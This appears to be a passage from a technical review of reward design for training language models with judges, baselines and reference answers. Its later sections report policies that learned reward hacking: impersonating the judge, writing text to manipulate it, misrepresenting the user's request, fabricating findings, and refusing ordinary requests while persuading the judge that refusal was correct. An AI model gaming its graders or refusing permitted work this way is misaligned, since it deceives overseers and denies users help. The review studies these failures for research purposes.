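A trainer can start with a baseline that is hard to beat, instead of renewing it. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, had the starting policy write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that a pointwise reward model scored highest. They call this answer the "ground truth", but it serves as the baseline. The reward is the probability that the policy's answer is better than the baseline, averaged over both orders of presenting the two answers.

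They varied the number of candidates in tests on a small model and averaged its results over six skills:

| Baseline answer | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| A single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better baselines generally produced better policies, up to the best of 30. Xu and colleagues think the decline after that comes from the pointwise model, which may give its highest scores to answers that exploit its mistakes. The decline is only half a point, smaller than the surprising advantage of the worst of five over a single sample. They attribute that advantage to consistency, since a single sample may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next. A simpler reading is that differences below a point are too small to support a conclusion.

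A very strong baseline is also hard to beat at the start of training. If the model that selected the baseline agreed perfectly with the training judge, a new sample would beat the best of 30 others only once in 31 attempts. The two sometimes disagree, so the actual win rate is higher.

A 70-billion-parameter model trained with pairwise rewards averaged 52.3 on Xu and colleagues' internal tests, compared with 50.9 for one trained with a classic reward model. Both runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO) rather than GRPO. Public benchmarks showed gains on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (52.1 to 55.1), and on instruction following (84.3 to 86.7), but a loss on coding (47.4 to 45.9). The pairwise judge was also about 3.5 points more accurate on two of three sets of fixed answers, so the use of a baseline answer may explain only part of the improvement.

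The model that PPO trains to predict rewards could not easily predict a win rate without the baseline answer as input. Adding the baseline to its input raised five of the six skill scores by two to three points. GRPO avoids this difficulty because all the answers in a group are compared with the same baseline.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o's answers as baselines. The policy earned a reward of 1 when the judge, Qwen3-235B, preferred its answer to GPT-4o's, and 0 otherwise. In the pointwise control, the same judge scored each answer from 1 to 10.

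| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Beating GPT-4o's answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10, with criteria for each prompt | 40.1 | 67.1 |

Judging against a baseline answer beat plain scoring by about four points for both models. But pointwise scoring with criteria written for each prompt did just as well, so a clear standard may matter more than a direct comparison. Judging against a baseline did slightly worse than plain scoring on creative writing and on the first version of Arena-Hard for both models.

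In these runs, the opponent was reportedly so strong that every answer in some groups lost, and those groups gave no signal. To address this, Huang and colleagues show the policy its failed answers with the judge's criticism, have it write improved versions, and add a successful one to the group. This reduced the number of groups with no winning answer by 32 percent and raised Llama's average to 50.2. On AlpacaEval, the new method needed 80 steps to match the final result of the baseline run, which took more than twice as long.

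### Letting the reward flatten on purpose

Flattening may help if the judge becomes less reliable as its scores rise. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a classic reward model, which scored the policy's answer and a baseline answer separately. The reward was the policy's probability of winning, calculated from the difference in scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Because the starting policy writes the baseline answer, training begins around the steepest part of the curve and slows as the policy's scores rise above the baseline's.

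When the small model Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on the raw reward, the reward kept rising while the win rate against the starting policy collapsed. After one pass through the data, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 0.1 percent with the raw reward and 70.8 percent with the shaped reward. When asked for slides about chips in aerospace, the policy trained on the raw reward produced a meaningless string of technical words. In a second pass, the win rate with the shaped reward stayed high, while two competing remedies that had worked at first began to fail.

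Much of the improvement came from limiting the reward. Rescaling scores by their running minimum and maximum, with no baseline, reached 67.0 percent after the first pass. The baseline also helped, since the same sigmoid did much worse without one. One baseline answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, probably because Fu and colleagues' reward model gives every answer a single score, so changing the baseline cannot change how answers to the same prompt rank. More baseline answers did make a difference in *RRC*, where each one produces a new verdict.

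Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted win probability with DeepSeek-V3's judgments. The two rose together until the predicted probability reached about 0.8, but above that it was a poor guide to DeepSeek-V3's judgments. The sigmoid is already flattening at that point, so it reduces the incentive to raise the score further where the reward model is least reliable.

Xu and colleagues similarly argue that once the policy easily beats the baseline on a prompt, its reward there becomes nearly flat, so more of the update comes from prompts where the two answers are close in quality. They say this reduces reward hacking, but their benchmarks do not measure hacking directly.

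The protection was weaker with GRPO. In Fu and colleagues' runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the raw reward kept rising between steps 1,700 and 4,200 while the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52. The shaped reward led to a similar decline, to about 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, the win rate didn't collapse under either reward, and the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 to 0.81.

Fu and colleagues suggest that shaping mainly helps PPO's critic, which GRPO does not have. GRPO's normalization is another possible explanation. Suppose four answers to the same prompt score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the baseline. The sigmoid compresses their rewards into the range from 0.953 to 0.998, but dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again, giving advantages of −1.64, +0.04, +0.68 and +0.92, so the update is as large as it would be without the sigmoid. Shaping still gives some protection, because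 the best answer's advantage is only 0.24 above the second-best's, compared with 0.89 for raw scores.

Flattening also did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was a longer period in which a trainer could stop and still have a good policy, and the reward leveling off was a signal to stop. Two of the researchers confirmed the gains of one PPO run by comparing 200 of its answers, drawn from checkpoints throughout training, with the starting policy's. One preferred the trained policy's answers 70.0 percent of the time and the other 71.5 percent.

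### A floor on quality

Comparing against a baseline can also guard against the side effects of training mainly on another reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to make fewer factual errors in long answers. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. Rewarding accuracy alone can lead a policy to give correct facts that do not answer the question. In an early run, the policy responded to a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with a few words about him and many accurate facts about immigration law.

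Chen and colleagues therefore added a small reward for beating the starting policy's answer:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[y \succ b]$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and the last term adds $\mu$ if the judge prefers answer $y$ to baseline $b$. The judge was the starting model, which wrote its own answer before comparing $y$ with $b$. GPT-4o measured the final win rates against the starting policy.

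| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and comparison ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

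Adding the comparison to the accuracy reward raised the win rate from 43.5 to 54.4 percent and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Saturation would do no harm here. If every answer in a group beats the baseline, each gets the same extra 0.1, which GRPO subtracts with the group mean, and the accuracy reward still separates the answers. If some answers become irrelevant and start to lose, they miss the extra 0.1 and score lower relative to the rest.

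The floor is only a penalty, however, and the policy will accept it if another reward adds more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, going from 29 to 44 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward, while a nine-point drop in the win rate subtracts only 0.009. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the same extra detail adds 0.004, which is less than the drop in the win rate subtracts.

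## Training experiments that grade against a reference answer

A judge that compares an answer with a baseline has to work out which is better. With a reference answer, part of that work is already done. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical questions, such as how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer contains a calculation that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), a warning against correcting too quickly, and a recommendation of about 150 mEq.

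With the reference, the judge only has to check whether the answer recommends about 150 mEq over four hours, rather than do the calculation, account for doctors starting with a partial correction, and choose a safe dose itself.

A trainer can turn that check into a reward in several ways. A yes-or-no match gives 1 to an answer that recommends the reference dose and 0 to any other. A graded score, say from 1 to 10, can give partial credit to an answer that calculates 780 mEq correctly but then recommends all of it at once. For a probability reward, which needs no verdict, the trainer places the reference answer after the policy's reasoning and measures the probability that the policy assigns to it.

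### How much a reference improves the judge

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi and colleagues had eleven open models judge pairs of answers from five human-preference datasets. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers.

| Judge's prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Detailed prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Judge first writes its own reference | 73.3% |
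| Same prompt, with GPT-4o's reference | 74.0% |
| Choose the answer closer to the reference | 77.7% |
| Detailed prompt, using the reference to check facts and quality | 79.1% |

Replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's improved results by less than a point. The large gains came from prompts that also included instructions for using the reference.

Weak judges benefited most from seeing a reference. With the detailed prompt, it raised Mistral-7B from 61.2 to 69.6 percent, but Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.6 to 85.9 percent, and Qwen-2.5-14B lost about a point. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points from references it wrote itself. This makes sense if a reference mainly supplies knowledge the judge lacks.

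References also helped judges that scored each answer alone, from 1 to 5. Their accuracy rose from 67.8 to 73.6 percent for the open models and from 80.0 to 81.7 percent for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For the open models, pointwise judging with a reference was about as accurate as pairwise judging without one, and pairwise judging with a reference was more accurate than either, at 79.1 percent.

Any two of the open judges agreed on 81.4 percent of verdicts with references, up from 76.6 percent without them. Some of this agreement comes from both being right more often, but judges that use the same reference can also repeat its mistakes. A gold measure that uses the same references as the training judge could therefore miss those mistakes.

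### Training with and without the reference

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether better verdicts lead to a better policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one run, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 for overall quality. In another, it was also given the reference answer and rated each answer against it.

| Reward | HealthBench, 1,000 prompts | GPQA-Diamond |
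|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.0818 | 0.3030 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 0.2489 | 0.3409 |
| Score from 1 to 10, with the reference | 0.3155 | 0.3775 |
| Score from 1 to 10, with criteria that GPT-4o wrote from the reference | 0.3194 | 0.3662 |

The reference raised the score on HealthBench, a test of free-form medical advice, by 27 percent. The gain on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond is less certain. It is about seven of the 198 questions, and the policy trained with references had scores with a standard deviation of 0.035 across repeated evaluations, almost as large as the gain. That standard deviation doesn't include variation between training runs.

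Criteria written from the reference worked about as well as the reference itself. In a separate test on HealthBench, criteria that o3-mini wrote after seeing the reference led to a score of 35.9 percent, compared with 32.4 percent for criteria it wrote without one. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the information in the reference, which a trainer can give the judge either directly or as criteria.

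Shi and colleagues trained two models on 60,000 prompts, using references that cost about $40 to generate with DeepSeek-V3. They first fine-tuned each model to reproduce the references. Each model then wrote five new answers to each prompt and judged all ten pairs itself. Finally, the researchers applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the best answer relative to the worst. The table gives results as percentages, starting from the fine-tuned models.

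| Signal for choosing the best and worst answers | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on references only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Similarity to the reference (BERTScore) | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| The model's own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
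| The model's own verdicts, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Judging without a reference added 12 to 16 points over fine-tuning. Showing the judge the reference added another 2 to 6 points, enough to match or beat the trained reward model. Both models clearly improved on coding and mathematics prompts. Qwen gained less on creative prompts, as one would expect when many different answers are good.

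The models generated all the answers for DPO before the DPO stage began, so these runs do not test how well the judge works when its judgments keep changing the policy.

### The probability of the reference as a reward

A policy can also supply the reward itself. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$, the trainer inserts the reference answer $y^*$, and the reward is the probability that the policy would have written exactly that answer:

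$$\pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average reward from sampling many final answers after the same reasoning and giving 1 for an exact match. VeriFree therefore optimizes the same objective as a yes-or-no match, but without the randomness of sampling a single answer. Suppose one line of reasoning leads to the correct answer 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent. With one sampled answer each, a yes-or-no match ranks the better reasoning first 28 percent of the time, ties the two 54 percent of the time and reverses them 18 percent of the time. VeriFree always gives them rewards of 0.7 and 0.6.

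The equation assumes that only one string is correct. If the reference is 8/5 and the policy usually writes 1.6, sound reasoning can earn a low reward. Zhou and colleagues found that one reference per question was still enough in practice. VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 33.3 to 46.9 percent, compared with 47.0 percent after training with a separate model that checked the answers.

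Longer references cause more trouble, because the probability of the whole answer is a product over its tokens, and one unlikely token can ruin it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_t p(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the reference, and $p$ is the probability the policy assigns to each token given the ones before it. In one of the paper's examples, the first of three tokens has a probability of 0.01 after one line of reasoning and 0.05 after another, while the other two stay at 0.7 and 0.9. The product of the three probabilities is five times higher in the second case, but their average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55.

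This protection also makes the reward less sensitive to the word that matters most, because the easy words dilute it. Suppose the reference is "150 mEq over 4 hours" and, for simplicity, each word is one token. The model gives "150" a probability of 0.9 after good reasoning and 0.1 after bad reasoning, and gives each of the other four words 0.9 in both cases. The product of the probabilities is nine times higher after good reasoning, while the average is 0.90 instead of 0.74. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore the size of that gap, but would also magnify random variation in the easy words.

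In Yu and colleagues' own test, the policy trained with the average scored 55.4 percent on TheoremQA, a set of science problems. The policy trained with a likelihood reward scored 33.5 percent, below the 41.4 percent the model scored before training. VeriFree limits this problem by excluding reference answers longer than about seven tokens.

RLPR also subtracts the probability the policy gives the reference answer without any reasoning, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. The subtracted amount is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO would remove it anyway. The limit matters because it gives zero to all reasoning that does no better than none. Leaving out this adjustment lowered TheoremQA accuracy by 2.7 points, and leaving out another step, which skips prompts whose rewards barely differ, lowered it by 2.9.

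| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B | Four general benchmarks | All seven, including math |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Match by fixed rules | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| Match by a trained model | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| Probability of the reference (VeriFree) | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 56.1 | 53.6 |

Only the rule-based run and RLPR clearly used the same training questions, so their comparison is the fairest. Across all seven benchmarks, RLPR's lead was 1.0 point with Qwen, 3.8 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 with Gemma2-2B.

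Part of the lead may come from partial credit. Yu and colleagues argue that when the correct answer is 200, an answer of 199 is generally better than 1, although a yes-or-no match marks both wrong. When they trained on mathematics data, adding the probability reward to the rule-based one raised TheoremQA accuracy from 44.8 to 48.8 percent but lowered accuracy on Minerva, another set of problems, from 50.0 to 49.0 percent.

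*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a policy learns nothing from VeriFree on very hard questions if it starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer. Using the logarithm of the probability helps, because a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand then counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the logarithm, to get a finer signal than a yes-or-no check.

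Zhou and colleagues are wary of earlier methods that use the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, because those methods also train the policy to write the reference answer after any reasoning, however poor. For example, if the reasoning ends with seven apples and the reference answer is six, the policy still learns to write six. VeriFree weights this part of the update by the probability of the reference answer given the reasoning, so bad reasoning contributes little.

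RLPR has a milder version of the same weakness. It replaces the policy's final answer with the reference before scoring, so if sound reasoning ends in a wrong answer, the whole response still gets a high reward.

### When the judge can solve the problem itself

If a reference mainly supplies missing knowledge, a judge that already has that knowledge should not need one. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 math problems. Their 27-billion-parameter judge never saw the reference answers. The reward was its estimate of the probability that a response's final answer was correct. They first calibrated the judge on 1,024 labeled answers from other models, so that about 80 percent of the answers it rates at 0.8 should be correct.

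| Reward | MATH500 after training on all problems | MATH500 after training on hard problems only |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 | – |
| Same base model, ordinary token probabilities | 75.5 | – |
| Calibrated judge, no reference | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| Answer key, with partial credit from the judge | – | 75.7 |

On the full set of problems, training with the calibrated judge raised accuracy by 4.65 points, almost exactly as much as training with the answer key. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so training alone does not explain the gain. The judge slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy throughout the 100 steps, and the gap did not widen, so there was no sign of reward hacking. Responses grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but the increase was nearly the same with the answer key.

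Each answer was graded only on whether it matched the answer key. In 57 percent of the groups, all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong, so the grades provided no training signal.

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy solved at most three times in eight attempts. Training with the judge's reward scored 1.2 points lower than training with the answer key. That gap is within the noise of a single run, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower, at 19.6 percent against 23.0. The judge had become overconfident, estimating on average that 28 percent of answers were correct when only 17 percent were.

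In this run the reward also included partial credit for the steps before the first error. The average reward was 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, a gap about a third as large as the gap with the answer key. Because these runs used Dr. GRPO, the smaller gap also meant smaller updates. Adding the partial credit to the answer key gave the best result, though its lead of 0.4 points over the key alone could easily be chance.

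These results support omitting reference answers only where the judge is strong. A 27-billion-parameter model can probably solve many problems that are difficult for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. When the judge's raw estimate was above 0.9, only about three quarters of answers were correct on code and graduate-level science, compared with 87 to 94 percent on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. The method also needs some known answers for calibration, although about a hundred may be enough.

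### Reference answers as examples

A judge can also be trained on the references without having them in its prompt. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning. The judge is given one answer at a time and learns to estimate the probability that the answer came from the reference set rather than the policy. That probability is the policy's reward. The policy and the judge are trained together, so once the policy has learned to copy some feature of the references, the judge has to learn to detect another difference.

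They first tried this on three tasks with exact answers, using a checker to measure the results:

| Training signal | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Arithmetic puzzles in code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Learned judge, smaller | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| Learned judge, larger | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |

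The references contained only final answers. Fine-tuning on them barely taught the policy multiplication, but training with the learned judge led it to develop its own reasoning and worked as well as training with the exact checker. The judge-trained policies were trained for more steps, so their small leads on the first two tasks don't show that the judge is a better reward. On molecular formulas, however, the policy also improved faster with the larger judge. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge could still rank answers when all of them were wrong, while the checker gave them all zero.

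In an open-ended writing experiment, the policy had to write a plausible research abstract from a prompt that named no field. All the reference abstracts came from biomedicine. Training with a learned judge led the policy to write almost entirely biomedical abstracts, on varied topics. A second run instead used a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to pick the real abstract from a pair. The policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

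Updating the judge may have prevented reward hacking, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The learned judge, Qwen3-14B, scored single abstracts, while the fixed judge was a different model and compared pairs.

The hardest task was to write an abstract for a US National Institutes of Health grant from its title alone. Human experts mistook the trained policy's abstract for the real one in 55 percent of comparisons, where random guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 44 percent before training and 21 to 37 percent for three frontier models. Five language-model judges made the same mistake in 35 percent of comparisons for the trained policy and at most 4 percent for the other models.

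The reward stayed informative because the judge kept adapting. The policy's success against it rose and fell repeatedly instead of settling at the maximum. The reward would become less informative if the judge could no longer distinguish the policy's answers from the references, or if it always could, since every answer would then get nearly the same low score. Bou and colleagues therefore skip updates to the judge when its accuracy gets too high.

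### Where a reference misleads

Fixed rules handle correct answers badly when the wording differs from the reference. In the bicarbonate example, a response could recommend three 50-mEq ampoules over four hours without writing "150". Yu and colleagues measured how reliably each reward ranked answers that humans had labeled correct above those labeled wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule-based match scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, mainly because it rejected correct answers. A trained checking model reached 0.69 on general questions, and the probability reward did better than both.

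Shi and colleagues tried using several references, but the gain was small. A majority vote over three judgments, each with a different reference, raised accuracy from 81.4 to 82.2 percent, and five references gave 82.3. Putting three references into one prompt was less accurate than their best prompt with a single reference.

The reference itself may also be flawed. The reference for the bicarbonate question shows how to calculate 780 mEq but not 150. A judge that checks for agreement will mark down an answer that gives another cautious dose, even if that dose is just as defensible. Turning the reference into criteria doesn't solve this, because the criteria for this question make "about 150 mEq" essential. Another reference in Gunjal and colleagues' data is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene, although the question also asks for an explanation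 and examples.

Imperfect references can still be useful. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, Shi and colleagues measured 83.2 percent accuracy without a reference, 83.4 with references from a weak 7-billion-parameter model, 85.0 with a 12-billion-parameter one and 85.6 with GPT-4o. In training, references from GPT-4o-mini raised Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval result by only 1.8 points over judging without them, but its Arena-Hard result by 16.6. The better references from DeepSeek-V3 produced less than a third of that Arena-Hard gain, so reference quality doesn't easily explain it.

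Having an expert correct some references raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a difficult dataset from 86.8 to 88.4 percent. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose 23 cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so new references could only raise its accuracy. None of these studies deliberately trained a policy on wrong references to see how closely it would follow them.

A policy can also learn to write better answers than the reference. A better answer to the bicarbonate question might recommend the same dose and add when to repeat the blood test and how to treat the underlying cause. Under Shi and colleagues' main prompt, the judge could lower the score for these additions because the reference lacks them. If a judge ignored the additions, its scores would saturate once every answer matched the reference.

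There is no direct evidence on how much this ceiling matters, because the trained policies did not reach it. Shi and colleagues' Llama model scored 73.1 percent on AlpacaEval and 58.7 on Arena-Hard, while DeepSeek-V3, which wrote its references, scored 84.8 and 94.9. Reinforced Adversarial Learning should in principle have the same limit, because its judge learns to detect any difference from the references, including an improvement.

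Finally, a policy may copy the reference's wording instead of its substance, such as by calling every dose "a prudent approach". Gunjal and colleagues argue that separate criteria reduce this risk, but the researchers do not measure it. Shi and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence of this risk. Rewarding overlap or similarity with the reference produced weaker policies than judging with no reference, on both models and both benchmarks. When GPT-4o had to choose the answer closer to the reference, its accuracy was 84.6 percent, about two points lower than without a reference.

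The policy that wrote grant abstracts imitated more than the references' wording. Bou and colleagues found that later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings. But the policy received only a title, so it made those findings up. Real abstracts often describe preliminary findings, so inventing them made the policy's abstracts look more like the references.

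## Training experiments checked by a stronger judge or known answers

A policy can earn more reward by inventing convincing findings, and detecting this requires a gold measure, such as a stronger judge or an answer key. The few training experiments that have one are the best evidence on how easily a policy can exploit each judging format. An answer key is safer because persuasive writing can't make a wrong result match it, whereas a stronger judge is sometimes misled.

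### Judges that reason and judges that do not

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge to score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave the score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first, which they learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then training with GRPO. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps, using the judges' expected scores as rewards.

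The smaller judges learned their standards from the gold judge, so if the training score rises while the gold score falls, the training judge is probably making errors rather than applying different standards.

When the judge did not reason, the policy hacked it every time. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the largest. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the policy hacked the judge under all of them. They also gave the largest judge a list of criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt. This made the judge more accurate, but the policy still hacked it.

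With judges that reasoned, training scores again came close to the maximum, and this time the gold scores rose too, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then quickly. But the Llama-3.1-8B policy got its high scores by refusing ordinary requests and surrounding each refusal with text meant to persuade a judge that refusing was correct. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this strategy. The gold judge's prompt already warned against answers written to manipulate it, and several rewritten prompts aimed at this trick did not help either.

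So the rising gold score measured how well the deception worked. The reasoning judges may have led the policy there because they had copied the gold judge's way of thinking, and its blind spots along with it. The way each judge learned predicted the outcome better than its accuracy did:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did gold scores keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
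| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then GRPO | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then GRPO | 89.3 | Yes |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters, multiplied by 100. The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, so a test on fixed answers would have rated them the same. But training with one led to ordinary reward hacking, while training with the other led to answers that also deceived the gold judge.

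The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on short, medium and long reasoning, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies hacked the short-reasoning judge most severely, and only policies trained with the long-reasoning judge achieved high gold scores.

### The same experiment with pairs

Liu and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with pairwise judges. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges, one with reasoning and one without, and rewarded each of Llama's answers with its win rate against the other answers to the same prompt. On fixed pairs, the judges agreed with the gold judge 94.8 and 90.0 percent of the time, respectively. Because win rates within a group always average one half, they tracked progress by comparing Llama's answers with GPT-4o's.

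As with separate scores, the policy severely hacked the judge that did not reason, while the reasoning judge produced a policy that the gold judge rated highly and that had again learned to deceive. Training took about six times as long on the same hardware, so the researchers did not run larger experiments.

They then tested one policy trained with each format on Arena-Hard 2.0, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, is included for comparison.

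| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, no style correction | Hard prompts, no style correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise 4B judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise 8B judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |

A high score in the first two rows is bad because it means the deception also worked on a different judge, with a different prompt and different questions. The two policies scored about equally on creative writing, but the one trained on comparisons scored far higher on hard prompts.

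The pairwise judge was twice the size of the pointwise one, so the results don't establish that pairwise training makes a policy more deceptive. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge, which would have made a fairer comparison, but they report no Arena-Hard scores for that policy. Arena-Hard also compares responses in pairs, which favors the policy trained on comparisons.

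One of the tricks does seem specific to pairwise judging. The policy's answers misrepresented the user's request in a way that made the rival answer look incomplete, and GPT-4.1 tended to accept the misrepresentation. Making the rival answer look worse can raise the policy's reward under a pairwise judge, but not under a pointwise judge, which scores each answer alone.

### Comparing solutions to mathematics problems

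Training results are easier to interpret when they are checked against a gold measure that the policy cannot deceive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The researchers knew the correct answers but, in the runs with a judge, used them only to measure progress.

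In the main pointwise run, the judge read one solution, reasoned about it and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favorable votes. The reward kept rising, but the gold measure, the policy's accuracy, peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent. By the time the pointwise run was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of the solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reasoning did little to protect this judge from manipulation.

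In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one, but the policy hacked the pairwise judge faster than the pointwise one. Both runs used the same total number of judgments, because they reduced the pointwise run from eight votes to seven.

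Their explanation is that comparison trains the policy more efficiently toward whatever the judge prefers, but doesn't help the judge recognize correct solutions, because its preferences also depend on things other than correctness. They call the experiment preliminary. It had no held-out problems, and they did not study the resulting solutions in detail.

The explanation is more plausible given how often two solutions tie on correctness. If the policy solves every problem 70 percent of the time, two solutions to the same problem are both right or both wrong in 58 percent of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). The share is higher if the policy averages 70 percent but some problems are easier than others. A pointwise judge that recognizes correct answers gives both solutions in such a pair the same reward. A pairwise judge has to choose one based on something else, such as style. It does this in more than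 half of its comparisons, even if it never makes a mistake about correctness.

Giving the judge a second text is not harmful in itself. In the paper's main experiment, the second text was a critique of the solution instead of a rival solution. The same policy wrote both, and it earned a reward as critic when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, and the judge's ability to recognize correct answers stayed about the same. This worked only with a limit on critique length. Without one, the critic learned to hack the reward by writing long critiques, which won almost every time.

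### A case where comparison did less damage

Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) report a contrasting result in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, which studied policies that have already learned the answers to their training problems and make up the reasoning afterwards. They created such policies by first training a 7-billion-parameter model mostly on final answers. In reinforcement learning, an answer check supplied the basic reward and a judge added a reward for sound reasoning. They then tested the policies on problems with known answers.

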